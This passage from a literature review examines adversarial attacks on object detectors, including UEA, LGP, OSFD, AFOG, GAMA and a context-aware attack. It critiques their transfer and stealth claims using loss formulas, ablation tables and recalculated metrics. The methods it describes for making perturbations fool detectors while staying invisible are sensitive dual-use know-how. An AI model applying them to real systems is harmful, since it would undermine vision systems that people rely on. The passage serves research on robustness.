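The abstract claims state-of-the-art attack performance on PASCAL VOC against both proposal-based and proposal-free detectors. It gives no mAP scores, distortion measurements or ablation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from stopping early and how much from cancelling noise. It also says earlier generators are hard to extend to large datasets, but the only dataset it names is PASCAL VOC, which UEA was trained on.

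### Does extra feature damage help an attack transfer?

Chow and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their measurements, attributing UEA's transfer to its high distortion. If they are right, reducing the distortion should make the attack transfer less well.

TransRPN gives some support to Liang and colleagues. It lowered SSD300's mAP by 42 percentage points, compared with UEA's 48, with much smaller pixel changes. The six-point gap may come from UEA's extra distortion or from other differences between the attacks. Larger pixel changes seem more likely to bring diminishing returns than no return.

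Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar but more cautious claim about transfer attacks in general in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*. They write that most such attacks produce visible artefacts when their success rate is fairly high, and that a large portion of the distortion "contributes less" to that success. They blame unnecessary changes and the lack of a suitable limit on perceptual distortion. Their claim is more cautious because "contributes less" could still mean some benefit, which the wording of the MI abstract rules out.

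An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate fails leaves no margin for a target that can tolerate more damage. DAG stops this way, and its perturbations hardly affected other detectors in Chow and colleagues' tests. DAG has no feature loss, so this result doesn't show that MI would transfer equally badly. The MI abstract seems to describe a threshold on feature damage. That would be a safer stopping rule than a check on the surrogate's output, because the attacker could set the threshold beyond the point where the surrogate fails.

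### Limiting the change to key regions

Wang and colleagues locate the important part of an object with a gradient-weighted activation map. The standard version, Grad-CAM, starts from one output of a network, such as its score y for "dog", and the channels A_k of a late feature map. It averages the gradient of y over all positions in each channel to get a weight α_k, then computes

M = max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

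at every position. A high value marks a place whose features raise the "dog" score.

Suppose a map has two channels, weighted 0.5 and −0.25. A cell on the dog's head has activations of 4 and 2, so its value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A cell on the grass has activations of 1 and 4, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the formula sets this to zero. The map is as coarse as the feature map, so it must be enlarged before it is laid over the image.

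The method uses the key region to limit both the extent and the strength of the perturbation. A direct way to do this is to scale the map from 0 to 1 and use it as a graded mask, so that a pixel with a weight of 0.5 gets half the generator's proposed change.

UEA's attention weights can't impose such limits because they act only on the training loss. UEA's attention map also covers whole proposal boxes, including any background inside them, while an activation map for "dog" may highlight little more than the head. However, this kind of activation map needs a surrogate model and its gradients. If the attacker applies it to each new image, the attack is no longer a single pass through the generator.

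Wang and colleagues also use deep features from a convolutional network to keep the altered image similar to the original, and then apply a median filter to correct colour deviations.

### How much the distortion scores improved

On the VOC data, Wang and colleagues report a 4% higher attack success rate than the baseline attack, with 8.6% higher PSNR, 92.3% lower mean squared error and 59.5% lower LPIPS. They don't name the detectors or the baseline attack in the abstract, or give any ablation or transfer results there.

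The rise in PSNR looks small given the fall in mean squared error. On a single image, a 92.3% fall in error always raises PSNR by 11.1 decibels. An 8.6% rise from 30 decibels is only 2.6 decibels, which corresponds to a 45% fall in error. Averaging across images could explain the gap. If the earlier generator badly distorted a few images, repairing those would greatly reduce the average error but have much less effect on the average PSNR. In that case, the error on a typical image fell by far less than 92.3%.

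A mask also lowers whole-image error while leaving the remaining noise just as visible. If a generator spreads its perturbation evenly and the attacker then confines it to 7.7% of the image at full strength, the mean squared error falls by 92.3%. Key regions tend to lie on the objects, where people are likely to look, although an object's texture may hide noise better than a plain sky.

The fall in LPIPS has a similar weakness. The method trains its generator to keep deep features similar, and LPIPS compares deep features, so the score would be likely to improve somewhat even if people noticed no difference. The abstract mentions no test with human viewers.

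There is better evidence that limiting an attack to sensitive regions makes it more effective for the same amount of distortion. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* traces a detector's strongest activations back to the input and changes only the areas that produced them. It claims a stronger effect than other gradient-based or GAN-based attacks at a given level of perturbation, in tests with RetinaNet, SSD300 and Faster R-CNN on COCO 2017 and VOC 2007.

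However, perturbing only a small region may reduce transfer. Liao and Wu (2020) perturbed larger areas than DAG does, covering potential objects as well as detected ones, and reported better transfer. They argue that the wider perturbation avoids overfitting to the detected objects. Limiting noise with an activation map could cause the same problem, since the map shows the regions the surrogate relies on. For example, noise on a dog's head may have little effect on a target that recognises dogs by their legs. Liao and Wu's result may not apply to trained generators, because they developed an optimisation attack, aimed at anchor-free detectors, which don't use preset reference boxes.

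### Smoothing the perturbation and losing attack strength

*Research and Application of the Median Filtering Method in Enhancing the Imperceptibility* (2024), a later paper, measures what is lost by hiding a generator's changes, which the two abstracts do not. It uses AdvGAN's network and the same kinds of loss as UEA, including the feature loss with proposal-based attention. It also multiplies the perturbation by a weight mask taken from a feature-extracting network. The paper describes the output of UEA and two other GAN-based attacks as noisy and easy to spot with the naked eye.

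To remedy this, it passes the perturbation through a median filter before adding it to the image. The filter replaces each value with the median of the values in a small window around it. If a 3×3 window holds 2, 3, 2, 4, 60, 3, 2, 3 and 4, the 60 in the middle becomes 3. This removes isolated spikes and mostly preserves smoother patterns. The photograph keeps its fine detail because only the perturbation is filtered.

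The paper reports that filtering raised SSIM by at least 17.2% and PSNR by at least 27.5%, and lowered LPIPS by at least 84.6%. SSIM can't exceed 1, so the unfiltered images must have scored 0.853 or less. That fits Chow and colleagues' score of 0.652 for UEA and confirms that this type of generator produced plenty of distortion that could be removed. Median filtering scored better than mean, Gaussian and bilateral filtering on all three measures. The visual scores were worse on COCO than on PASCAL VOC, which the paper attributes partly to COCO's more complex scenes.

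*Research and Application of the Median Filtering Method in Enhancing the Imperceptibility* tested median filter windows from 3×3 to 11×11. Larger windows made the images look cleaner but lowered the attack success rate, which the paper defines as the share of the detector's original mAP that the attack removes. Even with the smallest window, the detector recovered much of its ability to find birds, cats, dogs and horses. The paper suggests that the detector relies on fine detail for these classes, and that the filter also removes some of the smoother noise the attack depends on.

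### Better transfer or less waste

The evidence supports the more modest claim that earlier generators used more distortion than they needed. Removing the excess can make an attack fainter with little or no loss of success, which would explain how Wang and colleagues reduced the error and raised the success rate together. With the median filter, each further gain in stealth reduced the attack's success.

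Equal success against the surrogate is also weak evidence of equal transfer. UEA damaged Faster R-CNN, its surrogate, more than SSD300. An attack that almost completely disables the surrogate may lose much of its strength before that detector recovers, while a target that still finds some objects could recover sooner. The median filter tests use only a white-box Faster R-CNN with a VGG19 backbone, so they don't measure transfer.

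To show that stealth and transfer improve together, an attack would have to lower the mAP of unseen detectors more than UEA does while changing the image less. The MI abstract comes closest to claiming this. It reports subtler perturbations that work on both families of detector, but not that they transfer better than UEA's. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation* (Zhang, 2024) does claim to outperform earlier attacks when transfer and stealth are considered together, but it tests only image classifiers.

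## Object attention without a generator: LGP, OSFD and AFOG

Wei and colleagues' ablation left open whether UEA benefits from concentrating on objects. This is easier to test in optimisation attacks because they involve no generator, so a researcher can switch off the object weighting, rerun the attack on the same images and compare the results. Five such attacks concentrate on objects in different ways, and for four of them there is some test of what this contributes.

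### LGP: cheaper changes near objects

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents LGP, a white-box attack designed to make a detector treat every object as background. The team is different from the one behind TransRPN. For each real object, LGP selects ten of the detector's raw boxes before non-maximum suppression: the five that overlap the object most and the five with the highest scores. It then follows these boxes from round to round. Since every detector outputs boxes, this also works on detectors without region proposals.

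The loss has three terms:

L = L_shape + L_loc + L_cls.

L_shape pulls each box towards the wrong size. The target is a tenth of the box's width and height on ordinary photographs and three times its width and height on aerial images. L_loc falls as the box overlaps the real object less and its centre moves further from it. L_cls falls as the score for "background" rises.

The object attention sits in a separate penalty. LGP minimises L + 0.1 D, where D measures the change to the image, weighted by a map H. Inside a box 1.5 times the size of the object's own, the map is

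H(x, y) = √[ ((x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²) / (w² + h²) ],

where (x_c, y_c) is the object's centre and w and h are its width and height. Everywhere else, H is 1. A change at the object's centre therefore costs nothing, a change at the corner of its box costs half the normal amount, and a change to the distant background costs the full amount. In each round LGP relaxes the penalty only around objects that the detector still finds. Once an object disappears, further changes there become expensive again, which has a similar effect to DAG's rule of ignoring boxes that already fail.

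This penalty, unlike a mask, lets the attack alter the background if the benefit is large enough. Li and colleagues used a mask to stop attacks on Oriented R-CNN, a detector for aerial images with a clean mAP of 83.3%, from altering the background. The mask raised the mAP after LGP from 4.0% to 19.0%, and the mAP after PGD, a standard optimisation attack with no object weighting, from 10.0% to 54.4%. LGP therefore relies on the background, but much less than PGD does.

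### Stronger, but not fainter

Li and colleagues ran LGP directly against sixteen detectors, eight on COCO and eight on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs. It lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 51.0% to 1.5% and that of Deformable DETR, a faster-training version of DETR, from 60.7% to 12.3%. The weakest result was on Gliding Vertex, an aerial detector, whose mAP fell from 81.3% to 23.1%.

Their ablation compares three versions of the penalty, with the same attack loss in each:

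| Penalty on image changes | Faster R-CNN: FID | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Oriented R-CNN: FID | Oriented R-CNN: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal across the image | 1.12 | 2.8% | 0.177 | 11.5% |
| Lower near objects | 1.57 | 1.8% | 0.195 | 5.7% |
| Lower near objects still detected | 1.96 | 1.5% | 0.268 | 4.0% |

A lower FID between clean and attacked images means a less visible attack. Object weighting made the attack stronger and raised FID on both detectors, as one would expect when the attack penalizes some changes less.

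The trade-off was much better on Oriented R-CNN, where the basic object map halved the mAP and raised FID by 10%. On Faster R-CNN, it lowered mAP by one percentage point and raised FID by 40%. Testing whether the weighting can improve stealth would require adjusting the penalty until both versions left the same mAP and then comparing the images, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

Running LGP for more rounds against Faster R-CNN reduced the distortion without weakening the attack. The FID fell from 5.02 after 10 rounds to 1.96 after 50 and 1.00 after 150, but the time per image rose from about 2 seconds to 8.6. LGP is even slower on some one-stage detectors because it has to sort through thousands of boxes in each round. On one of them, RepPoints, 50 rounds took 21.3 seconds per image.

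### Does a fainter LGP perturbation transfer worse?

For transfer, Li and colleagues built attacks on Faster R-CNN and held all of them to a similar distortion, a PSNR-B of about 40 decibels. (PSNR-B is a version of PSNR that also penalises blocky artefacts.) They tested the images on four detectors with other designs:

| Target | No attack | TOG | DAG | LGP | LGP, three backbones combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
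| ATSS | 54.0% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| FCOS | 54.0% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| GFL | 59.0% | 42.7% | 32.7% | 34.2% | 15.6% |
| DetectoRS | 61.0% | 41.4% | 27.6% | 30.5% | 17.5% |

DAG, which has no object map, did better than LGP on three of the four targets. Li and colleagues say this is because DAG only needs to cause wrong labels, while LGP has to make objects vanish. The comparison shows no transfer advantage from object weighting. Combining perturbations from Faster R-CNNs with three different backbones improved transfer far more.

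DAG's result is also surprising because its perturbations hardly affected other detectors in Chow and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues modified the older attacks slightly to improve their results, and in their tests DAG had to reach the same distortion as the other attacks instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate failed. This fits the view that an attack must go somewhat beyond the point where the surrogate fails if it is to transfer to other detectors.

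Li and colleagues write that FID is "almost proportional" to transferability, and conclude that imperceptible perturbations tend to transfer badly. A plausible reason is that a very faint perturbation has to exploit details peculiar to the surrogate, while a larger one can damage features that many detectors use.

Their published figures only partly support the claim. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows the average share of clean mAP that two other detectors lost on images made with each surrogate. The paper's figures for Deformable DETR appear to be in reverse order, since they give a white-box score of 38.6% where another table gives 12.3%. The averages below correct for this.

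| Surrogate | Images | FID | Average mAP lost by other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | COCO | 1.36 | 24% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 1.96 | 66% |
| TOOD | COCO | 3.32 | 63% |
| Oriented R-CNN | DOTA | 0.268 | 66% |
| S²A-Net | DOTA | 0.317 | 55% |
| AO2-DETR | DOTA | 0.416 | 39% |

On COCO, the faintest perturbations transferred worst. But perturbations made with TOOD, a one-stage detector, had an FID 69% higher than those made with Faster R-CNN and transferred slightly less well. On DOTA, by contrast, the perturbations with the lowest FID transferred best. Li and colleagues put the rest of their transfer results in a supplement, so they may have had more evidence, but these six surrogates don't show a proportional relation between FID and transfer.

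The type of surrogate better explains the results in the table. Deformable DETR and AO2-DETR are the two transformers, and the perturbations built on each transferred worst on its dataset. Li and colleagues describe a large gap between perturbations from CNN-based and transformer-based detectors, which they take as evidence that the two kinds of detector make decisions very differently. Perturbations built on CNN detectors reduced the transformers' mAP by 56% to 62%, while those built on transformers reduced the CNN detectors' mAP by only 24% to 39%.

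In the white-box tests, all six detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone, so "transformer" here describes the part that turns features into boxes. LGP attacks the boxes and scores that this part produces, so a gap between detector families is more likely with LGP than with an attack on backbone features.

### OSFD: suppress the object, amplify its surroundings

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) attacks the backbone instead. Its method, OSFD, relies on a detector's backbone producing large feature values where there are objects and values near zero elsewhere, so it doesn't compute an attention map.

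OSFD changes the image x' to maximise

L = Σ_i (1/N_i) Σ_j [ F_ij(T(x')) − k F_ij(x) ]²,

where F_ij is feature value j at stage i of the backbone, N_i is the number of values at that stage, and k is 3. T is a random transformation of the altered image in each round. It rotates the image by up to 7 degrees or enlarges it slightly, then blurs it. The centre of rotation is usually near the centre of an object, so OSFD needs to know where the objects are.

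Suppose a cell on a car has a feature value of 4 in the clean image. The altered image starts at about 4, and the loss measures the squared difference between this value and three times the clean value, which is 12. Since 4 is below 12, the attack can increase the difference by pushing the value down. A cell just beside the car has a clean value of 0.1, which triples to 0.3. If the rotation moves the car's edge onto that cell, its value might be 2. This is above 0.3, so the attack pushes it up. The loss therefore suppresses the car and strengthens false signals around it.

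Ding and colleagues limited the change to 5/255 per pixel and ran 200 rounds on 2,000 PASCAL VOC images. They built attacks on four surrogates and tested each on seven other detectors, whose clean mAP was between 52.1% and 71.7%. The average mAP of those seven after each attack was:

| Surrogate (backbone) | TOG | NRDM | OSFD, standard augmentation | OSFD, own augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
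| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 37.3% | 27.2% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| VFNet (ResNet-50) | 21.5% | 13.8% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 13.0% | 14.7% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin) | 12.3% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 5.4% |

NRDM is an older feature attack that Ding and colleagues treat as OSFD with k = 1. They ran it with the same standard augmentation, random image resizing, so the NRDM column and the one to its right differ only in k. Tripling the clean features lowered the average in all four rows, by more than 8 points in three of them. This is good evidence that suppressing object features improves transfer.

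The evidence about surroundings comes from a second ablation, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Without rotation, resizing or blurring, the average mAP of the other detectors rose from 3.9% to 19.5%, making the attack weaker than NRDM and TOG. Ding and colleagues explain that the cells beside an object then never exceed three times the clean value, so the loss suppresses features everywhere and amplifies none.

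If this explanation is right, attacks should not perturb the object alone. A detector places a box by the contrast between an object's features and those around it. An attack that weakens the object but leaves its edges intact may only lower the box's confidence, and a target detector with stronger features could still find the object. False signals next to the object blur its edge and produce extra boxes. In Ding and colleagues' sample images, large objects break up into several small boxes, and small objects vanish among new ones. Creating such signals requires changes beyond the object's outline, which a tight mask would prevent. Liao and Wu's finding that perturbing larger areas improves transfer is consistent with this.

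But the ablation doesn't fully establish this. Random transformations also improve transfer simply by keeping an attack from relying on exact pixel positions in the surrogate. Standard resizing alone lowered the average from 19.5% to 5.8%, and OSFD's object-centred version lowered it only another 1.9 points, to 3.9%. On Ding and colleagues' account, standard resizing would also shift edges and so amplify some of the surroundings. An experiment that kept the transformations but blocked amplification could separate the two effects.

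OSFD's results also complicate the gap between detector families seen with LGP. Attacks built on Faster R-CNN lowered the score of DETR, a transformer with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 62.3% to 0.4%. YOLOX, a CNN-based detector with a different backbone, fell from 71.7% to 14.4%, and Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone fell from 65.6% to 7.7%. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones share similar weaknesses. TransRPN's results on SSD with ResNet-50 did not follow that pattern, but feature attacks can evidently transfer from CNN to transformer detectors.

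Ding and colleagues report no image-quality measure, but they cap pixel changes at 5/255, far below UEA's largest changes. Like TransRPN, OSFD transfers well without changes that large, but it needs 200 rounds per image.

### Changing the company an object keeps

OSFD disturbs the object's immediate surroundings. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie et al., 2022) uses the rest of the scene. Detectors learn that some objects usually appear together, so a false label should be more convincing if the other labels in the picture fit it.

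Cai and colleagues' attack has a specific aim, such as making a detector label a bird as a table. They first count how often each pair of classes appears together in a training set, and record typical distances and sizes. In their example, the probability of a chair given a table is 0.46. The attack can then create what they call "helper objects" by relabeling a second bird as a chair and adding a phantom chair where one would normally stand.

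The attack minimises the surrogates' own training loss, with false labels in place of the true ones. It starts with the bird alone and tests the image on the target. Each time it fails, it adds one helper and tries again, up to a limit of five helpers and six queries. The target returns only its usual boxes and labels, and the attack stops when these show that it has succeeded. This feedback makes the setting slightly easier than pure transfer.

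Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together as surrogates and tested six other detectors, including DETR and Deformable DETR, on 500 images from each of two datasets. An attempt counted as a success if the target reported the false label in roughly the right place. With a maximum change of 20/255, the average success rates across the six targets were:

| Images | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers chosen by context |
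|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 28.9% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| COCO | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30.4% |

Helpers with random labels and positions produced about two thirds of the gain on PASCAL VOC and nearly four fifths on COCO. Some of this may come from extra attempts, since both helper versions can try again after the no-helper attack has failed. Knowing which objects belong together adds the remaining 5.4 points on PASCAL VOC and 2.5 on COCO. This small benefit comes from spreading the attack over more of the scene instead of concentrating it on one object.

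### AFOG: a learned attention map

LGP and the context-aware attack decide in advance which regions matter. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, argue that the most vulnerable pixels may not be the ones a person would pick. Their attack, AFOG, learns the attention map along with the perturbation:

x' = Π(x + A∘P).

The perturbation P starts as random noise, and the attention map A starts at 1 for every pixel. Π clips the result so that no pixel moves more than 0.031 from its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss adds up how far the detector's boxes and class scores have moved from its predictions on the clean image. In each of ten rounds, AFOG uses the gradient of this loss to update both A and P, giving larger multipliers in A to pixels whose perturbation does more damage.

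In the paper's examples, AFOG's attention map first focuses on the main objects, then spreads to nearby areas and some unexpected ones, such as the sky above a boat. When AFOG fails, the map has often missed the main object. In one failed case, it largely missed a fire hydrant, which the detector still found. AFOG also disrupts DETR's own attention layers, which are separate from this map. In a picture of an elephant, the attention between a point on the animal and the rest of its body gradually disappeared.

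Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve transformer detectors on COCO. They also tested two variants, one that tries to make every object vanish and one that tries to create false objects:

| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | Vanishing variant | Fabrication variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
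| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| ViTDet | 54.9% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| InternImage | 56.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| FocalNet | 58.5% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

These results are all white-box, as is the paper's headline gain of up to 30.6% from attention. That gain is the percentage difference between the mAP left after AFOG and the mAP left after the same attack without the learned map. It is 30.6% for InternImage and averages 15.1% over all the models.

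InternImage kept 7.3% mAP under AFOG, so without attention it would have kept about 9.5% or 10.5%, depending on which score the percentage refers to. The learned attention map therefore accounts for only two or three points of the drop from 56.9%, and the plain attack accounts for the rest. Yahn and colleagues ran no transfer tests, so the percentage does not cover black-box attacks.

AFOG's claimed advantage of up to 83% over existing attacks mostly reflects its access to the target model. On Swin, AFOG left 7.3% mAP, which is 82.7% lower than the 42.3% left by the next strongest attack in the paper's comparison. AFOG had full access to Swin, while the other attack was built on a surrogate.

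In the same comparison, UEA and DAG both had a budget of 0.063, twice AFOG's. UEA left DETR at 28.5% and Swin at 50.7%, while DAG left them at 28.6% and 50.7%, so UEA's large advantage over DAG is gone. Yahn and colleagues took these figures from another paper, so details of the setup may differ. The equal budget may explain the result, since Chow and colleagues attributed UEA's advantage to its high distortion. Or perhaps neither attack transfers well to these transformers, which would hide any difference between them.

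Even with its attention map, AFOG changed 97% of pixels on DETR with ResNet-50, so attention doesn't make the perturbation more local. The SSIM was 0.87. On Faster R-CNN, AFOG had a lower SSIM than TOG at the same maximum pixel change (0.788 compared with 0.862) but also a lower L2 norm, so the claim that AFOG is less perceptible depends on the measure. Yahn and colleagues give no distortion figures for AFOG without the map, so the effect of attention on stealth is unknown.

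### Confining the change to predicted boxes

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* uses an actual mask. In each round, it updates the image by

x'_(i+1) = x'_i + λ (∂L/∂x'_i)∘M,

where L is the detector's training loss for boxes, confidence and classes, and λ is the step size. The mask M is the sum of all the boxes that the detector predicts on the current image. Pixels outside them stay unchanged in that round, and a pixel inside two overlapping boxes gets twice the step. If the attack creates a false box, the mask grows to include it.

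The attack stops when it reaches a chosen success rate or distortion level, or when no boxes remain. Distortion is 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images.

The transfer tests use five sizes of YOLOv8, a recent one-stage detector, as surrogates. The similarity scores below come from a single sample image of a bear, and the other columns give mAP on COCO:

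| Surrogate | Similarity to the original | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27.90% | 22.90% | 32.47% |
| YOLOv8n (smallest) | 0.9996 | 13.57% | 10.69% | 17.22% |
| YOLOv8s | 0.9962 | 9.68% | 7.31% | 13.66% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.9925 | 7.03% | 5.01% | 10.69% |
| YOLOv8l | 0.9580 | 6.36% | 4.35% | 10.18% |
| YOLOv8x (largest) | 0.9436 | 5.32% | 3.58% | 8.57% |

Images built on YOLOv8x reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 81%, RetinaNet by 84% and Swin by 74%. According to the paper, larger surrogates produce more general perturbations. They also required more distortion, 141 times as much for YOLOv8x as for YOLOv8n on the bear image, and the paper notes that the changes become more visible. Transfer and distortion rise together in every row of the table, which fits Li and colleagues' remark about FID better than most of their own figures do. But surrogate size changes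 too, so the table can't show whether size or distortion improves transfer. Running YOLOv8n at the same distortion as YOLOv8x would separate the two effects.

The scoring also makes the attack look stronger. The tests count only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an attack that lowers a correct box's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 removes that box from the count.

The paper's comparison with UEA is unreliable because it appears to swap the labels on UEA's results. It credits UEA with a 92.65% success rate on one-stage detectors and 71.47% on two-stage detectors, and concludes that UEA, unlike the new attack, is inconsistent. In Wei and colleagues' results, however, UEA reduces mAP to 5% on the two-stage Faster R-CNN, its surrogate, and to 20% on the one-stage SSD300. The paper therefore presents the ordinary gap between white-box and black-box success as a weakness on two-stage detectors.

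The new attack's figures in that comparison, 93.25% and 92.47%, match two especially favourable transfer results, from YOLOv8l to YOLOv8n and from RetinaNet to Faster R-CNN. The datasets and detectors also differ from UEA's. The fairest reading is that UEA removed 71% of SSD300's mAP and the box attack removed 74% to 84% from three newer surrogate-target pairs. These results don't establish that either attack transfers better. The paper also never runs its attack without the mask, so it doesn't show what confining the changes to boxes achieves.

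### Which designs have ablation evidence

| Attack | How it focuses | Ablation for stealth | Ablation for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGP | Lower penalty on changes near objects | Yes, but FID got worse as the attack got stronger | None |
| OSFD | Suppresses object features, amplifies those nearby | None | Yes, a clear gain |
| Context-aware attack | Adds helper objects that fit the false label | None | Yes, a small gain over random helpers |
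| AFOG | Learns a multiplier for each pixel | None | None; the gain is white-box |
| Distortion-aware box attack | Masks out everything except predicted boxes | None | None |

None of the five has shown that attention improves stealth. The best evidence that it improves transfer comes from OSFD, which doesn't confine its pixel changes to objects. OSFD applies its object weighting to features, as UEA does. UEA's map covers whole proposal boxes, so it may already reach some of the edges that OSFD exploits, but UEA has no term that treats an object and its surroundings differently. OSFD's results suggest that such a term is worth testing in a generator.

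## GAMA and LPD-Attack: generators trained on scenes with many objects

TransRPN and OSFD transfer well with small pixel changes but are slow, while UEA's generator is fast but distorts images heavily. Two attacks from 2022, GAMA and LPD-Attack, use trained generators but change each pixel value by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

GAMA and LPD-Attack both train their generators with a multi-label classifier, rather than a detector, as the surrogate. The classifier predicts which kinds of object are in a picture ("person, bicycle") but not where they are. Overlapping teams at the University of California, Riverside, developed the two attacks, and both papers claim to be the first to train a generator on scenes with several objects. UEA's training images from PASCAL VOC already included such scenes, so the claim holds only for attacks that use classifiers as surrogates.

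### Testing a classifier attack on a detector

Any vision model can process the images that a perturbation generator produces, so researchers test transfer to a detector by passing its test images through the trained generator and measuring the detector's mAP on the output. The generator gets no feedback from the detector at any stage. This goes beyond the cross-model transfer that Nguyen and colleagues describe, because the target differs in task as well as design.

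A generator trained against a classifier can work against a detector because developers commonly build detectors by training a backbone to classify photographs, then adding the parts that place boxes and training the network again. A generator that disrupts a classifier's intermediate features may therefore disrupt similar features in a detector's backbone. Because a classifier has no region proposals or boxes, the generator can't come to depend on those of one detector, but it also gets no direct information about where the objects are.

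### How GAMA uses CLIP

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trains its generator using CLIP, a public model that learned from about 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP was trained to bring each image's embedding close to that of its own text, so a photo of a sofa and a bottle should match "a photo depicts sofa and bottle" better than "a photo depicts car and bicycle".

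GAMA first prepares text prompts that each name two classes from the training set. PASCAL VOC's 20 classes allow 20² = 400 combinations, but GAMA keeps only pairs that occur together in at least one training image. Prompts with three classes would suit crowded scenes better, but they would need a table of 8,000 entries for VOC and 512,000 for COCO's 80 classes, which Aich and colleagues consider too laborious.

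Each training step then works as follows:

1. CLIP computes the embedding c of the clean image.
2. GAMA draws a random batch of prompts and keeps t, the text embedding least similar to c.
3. The generator alters the image, and GAMA clips the result to the 10-level limit.
4. The surrogate classifier computes features z for the clean image and ẑ for the altered one, both at the same middle layer.
5. GAMA updates the generator to reduce L = L_surr + L_img + L_txt.

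The three terms are

L_surr = cos(z, ẑ),

L_img = −‖c − ẑ‖² / K,

L_txt = ( ‖ẑ − t‖² + max(0, α − ‖ẑ − z‖) ) / K,

where K is the length of the embedding (512 in the main tests) and α is 1. L_surr turns the altered features away from the clean ones, and L_img moves them away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image. L_txt pulls them towards the wrong text and penalises them for staying within a distance α of the clean features.

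GAMA uses the two sets of clean image features to push the perturbed image away from its real content. It uses text only to provide an incorrect target, and never uses a true caption.

GAMA normalises all these vectors. If this means scaling them to length 1, a distance of 1 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the margin in L_txt has no effect once the features have turned that far. L_surr and L_img have no such cutoff and, like UEA's feature loss, keep rewarding further damage, but GAMA's pixel limit restricts how distorted the image can become.

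It isn't obvious why the text should help. Aich and colleagues choose a surrogate layer whose output is the same length as CLIP's embedding, but the two networks were trained separately, so the hundredth number in one has no particular connection with the hundredth in the other. The text embedding may serve less as a description than as an arbitrary direction for pushing the features, much like UEA's random target. In an ablation on two classifiers, each added loss term made the attack stronger, but the ablation didn't include a random vector in place of t.

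Some evidence suggests that the choice of CLIP model matters a great deal. Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary material for "GAMA"*, tried five versions of CLIP and tested the resulting generators on six VOC classifiers. ViT-B/16, the version used in the main tests, cut average accuracy from 83% on clean images to 33%. The other four cut it to between 48% and 50%, about the same as the 49% left by BIA, an earlier generator attack that doesn't use CLIP. Chance in training doesn't explain the gap, since five runs with different random seeds all ended between 31% and 34%. (The supplement names ResNet-152 as the surrogate for this comparison, but the ViT-B/16 scores are those that the main paper gives for VGG19, and BIA's 49% is also for VGG19.) On ImageNet classifiers, the other versions still beat BIA, but by less than ViT-B/16 did.

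### GAMA's results on four detectors

Aich and colleagues tested GAMA on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR, all trained on COCO. They also retrained four earlier generator attacks on the same images for comparison. Two of these, GAP and CDA, attack the surrogate's final output, while TAP and BIA attack its middle-layer features. The main paper covers generators trained on PASCAL VOC, and the supplement covers those trained on COCO. The average mAP of the four detectors was 59.4% on clean images and fell to these levels:

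| Generator's training images | Surrogate | GAP | CDA | TAP | BIA | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | VGG19 | 39.9% | 24.4% | 32.9% | 29.9% | 17.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | ResNet-152 | 38.0% | 27.9% | 34.6% | 26.4% | 12.1% |
| COCO | VGG19 | 31.1% | 32.7% | 11.3% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| COCO | ResNet-152 | 13.4% | 28.3% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| COCO | DenseNet-169 | 24.5% | 27.7% | 15.2% | 22.5% | 5.6% |

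These scores use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so they are not comparable with the lower clean scores in the AFOG tests.

GAMA removed between 69% and 91% of the clean mAP. The strongest generator, trained on COCO with a DenseNet-169 surrogate, cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 58.2% to 7.8% and DETR's from 60.7% to 3.7%. In Chow and colleagues' transfer tests, UEA removed 38% to 56% of the mAP from the four detectors, and its largest pixel change was nearly nine times GAMA's limit. The detectors and images differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks. But they show that a trained generator can transfer to detectors without UEA's level of distortion. Earlier evidence had established this only for optimisation attacks.

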